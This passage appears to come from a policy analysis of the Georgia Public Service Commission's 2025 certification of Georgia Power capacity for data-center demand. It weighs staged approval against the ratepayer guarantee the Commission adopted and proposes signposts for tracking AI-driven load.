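The Commission's staff proposed a plan of this kind in November 2025. They wanted the Commission to certify 3,125 MW immediately, enough for customers who had already signed contracts. They recommended conditional approval for another 4,298 MW, which Georgia Power could acquire as new customers signed contracts under the stricter rules. If contracts came after March 16, 2026, the staff would use a faster procedure to certify more plants. They recommended rejecting the remaining 2,463 MW.

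Later events give a rough test of this plan. Commitments grew by only 500 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026), and then by 3,200 MW in April alone. The April increase almost certainly came from OpenAI's planned 3.2 GW data center near Savannah, described in *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* (Lutz, 2026). Georgia Power's *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026) records that a contract of that size passed the Commission's review on August 26.

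OpenAI's contract allows for 1 GW of reductions at times of peak demand. Supplying the other 2.2 GW, plus the 24.5 percent reserve the staff used in planning, would require about 2.75 GW of plants, almost two-thirds of the conditional list. So the signpost would have worked, but about eight months after the Commission actually voted. If construction had started that much later, gas plants due in November 2029 would have opened in mid-2030.

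Metered demand is stronger evidence of electricity use than a signed contract, though it comes later. Georgia Power's schedules for the 22 customers that had contracts in March 2026 add up to about 1.9 GW in 2026 and 4.6 GW in 2027. If those customers used only half the scheduled power, as data centers in Texas did, the shortfall in 2027 would be 2.3 GW. Outsiders may soon be able to check whether customers meet their schedules, because Georgia Power has agreed with the staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission to publish a twice-yearly report on its data center customers' performance.

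The next table lists measurable signposts for AI demand. The thresholds in the last column are illustrative.

| Signpost | Recent value | Sign of low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the world's AI computing capacity | 2.6 times | Below 1.4 times, the rate at which chips become more efficient |
| Power drawn by Georgia's contracted customers | 1.9 GW scheduled for 2026, 4.6 GW for 2027 | Half of the schedule or less |
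| Large projects leaving Georgia's pipeline | 2.9 GW in the first quarter of 2026 | Exits exceed entries for a year, and commitments fall too |

The worldwide figure can change before local demand does, but it doesn't show where companies will build. Georgia could lose projects while AI keeps growing elsewhere. Its governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, campaigned on a temporary statewide moratorium on data centers, according to *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (Swartz, 2026). Georgia Power's planners therefore need to watch state politics as well as chip sales.

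Signposts can also give false alarms. The capacity that Georgia's committed customers had started building stayed at 3.7 GW for four quarters, through mid-2025, then nearly doubled in the next quarter. A planner who treated the flat year as proof of weak demand would have canceled plants just before the increase. Delays are also hard to interpret. RMI cites a May 2026 JP Morgan analysis that found more than 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction. Developers may have lost interest, or they may have been waiting for electricity, in which case canceling power plants would make the delays worse.

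### The regulator still has to approve a number

An obvious objection to regime maps is that a utility commission has to approve or reject specific plants. Georgia law requires the state's commission to certify a plant if "there is or will be a need" for it when the plant starts operating. In July 2025, Capitol Beat reported that Georgia Power and the commission's staff had admitted in an agreement that the exact need was hard to determine, but the plan before the commission still called for up to 8,500 MW.

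Planners who favor approving plants in stages answer that the regulator can approve several numbers, each with a condition. RMI recommends approving a first group of plants for demand the utility has verified, and linking later groups to signed contracts, deposits or construction progress. The Georgia staff's plan, which sorted every proposed plant into one of three lists, shows that this can be done.

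The regret table also suggests how large the unconditional part should be. Suppose that each gigawatt causes a loss of 7 if the utility builds it and nobody needs it, and a loss of 3 if customers need it and it comes late. The regulator should then approve a gigawatt now only if the chance that customers will need it is at least 70 percent, which means approving capacity up to the 30th percentile of the demand forecast. Georgia Power uses the median, which would be right only if the two losses were equal. The company's simulations already produce the whole distribution, so the Commission could ask for a different percentile without new modeling.

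Conditions are a less convincing answer when time is short. A utility can't wait for proof of demand in 2029 before starting a plant that takes four years to build, and RMI notes that turbine backlogs are growing. The staff also expected delays to cost money. One of their proposals would have let Georgia Power certify plants beyond its contracts only if the company paid the extra financing and construction costs of waiting for customers to sign.

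The Commission chose a guarantee instead of stages. Nine days before the vote, Georgia Power and the staff agreed that the Commission should approve the whole request. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity* requires the company to set its rates for 2029 to 2031 as if large customers were paying at least a fixed minimum. Their payments must also put downward pressure of at least $8.50 a month on a typical household's bill. If data centers pay less than the minimum, Georgia Power bears the loss. Now Georgia's *Georgia Power’s plan for powering data centers* reports that Trokey told the Commission this addressed the staff's "core concern of protecting ratepayers from speculative load forecasts". The staff could therefore support building everything without becoming more confident about demand, just as a guarantee lowers the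 flip for households in the invented example.

The new gas plants will open in November 2029 and November 2030 and should run for 45 years, but the guarantee covers only roughly the first two years of the earliest ones. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025) states that the Commission would have "ample time to alter or reverse certification" if the contracts didn't come. That is true only for the first year or two, because by 2029 Georgia Power will have spent most of the construction money, and the staff's lawyers doubt that the Commission could then refuse to let the company recover those costs.

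So far, demand has supported the case for building everything. One commissioner said after the vote that it had settled the state's power needs until 2031. Seven months later, Southern's executives announced that customers had already claimed all the new capacity and more (Swartz, 2026, *Southern Company's data center pipeline keeps filling up*). But these were commitments, and most of those customers have yet to draw the power they reserved.

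Georgia Power and its sister company in Alabama are seeking bids for more plants into the next decade, which could raise the five-year investment plan of their parent, Southern, from $85 billion to $100 billion. A commission with a new Democratic majority, elected in November 2026, will regulate the Georgia part of that expansion. If the commission can wait for the 2027 meter readings before approving the largest plants, it will know how much of the scheduled 4.6 GW arrived.
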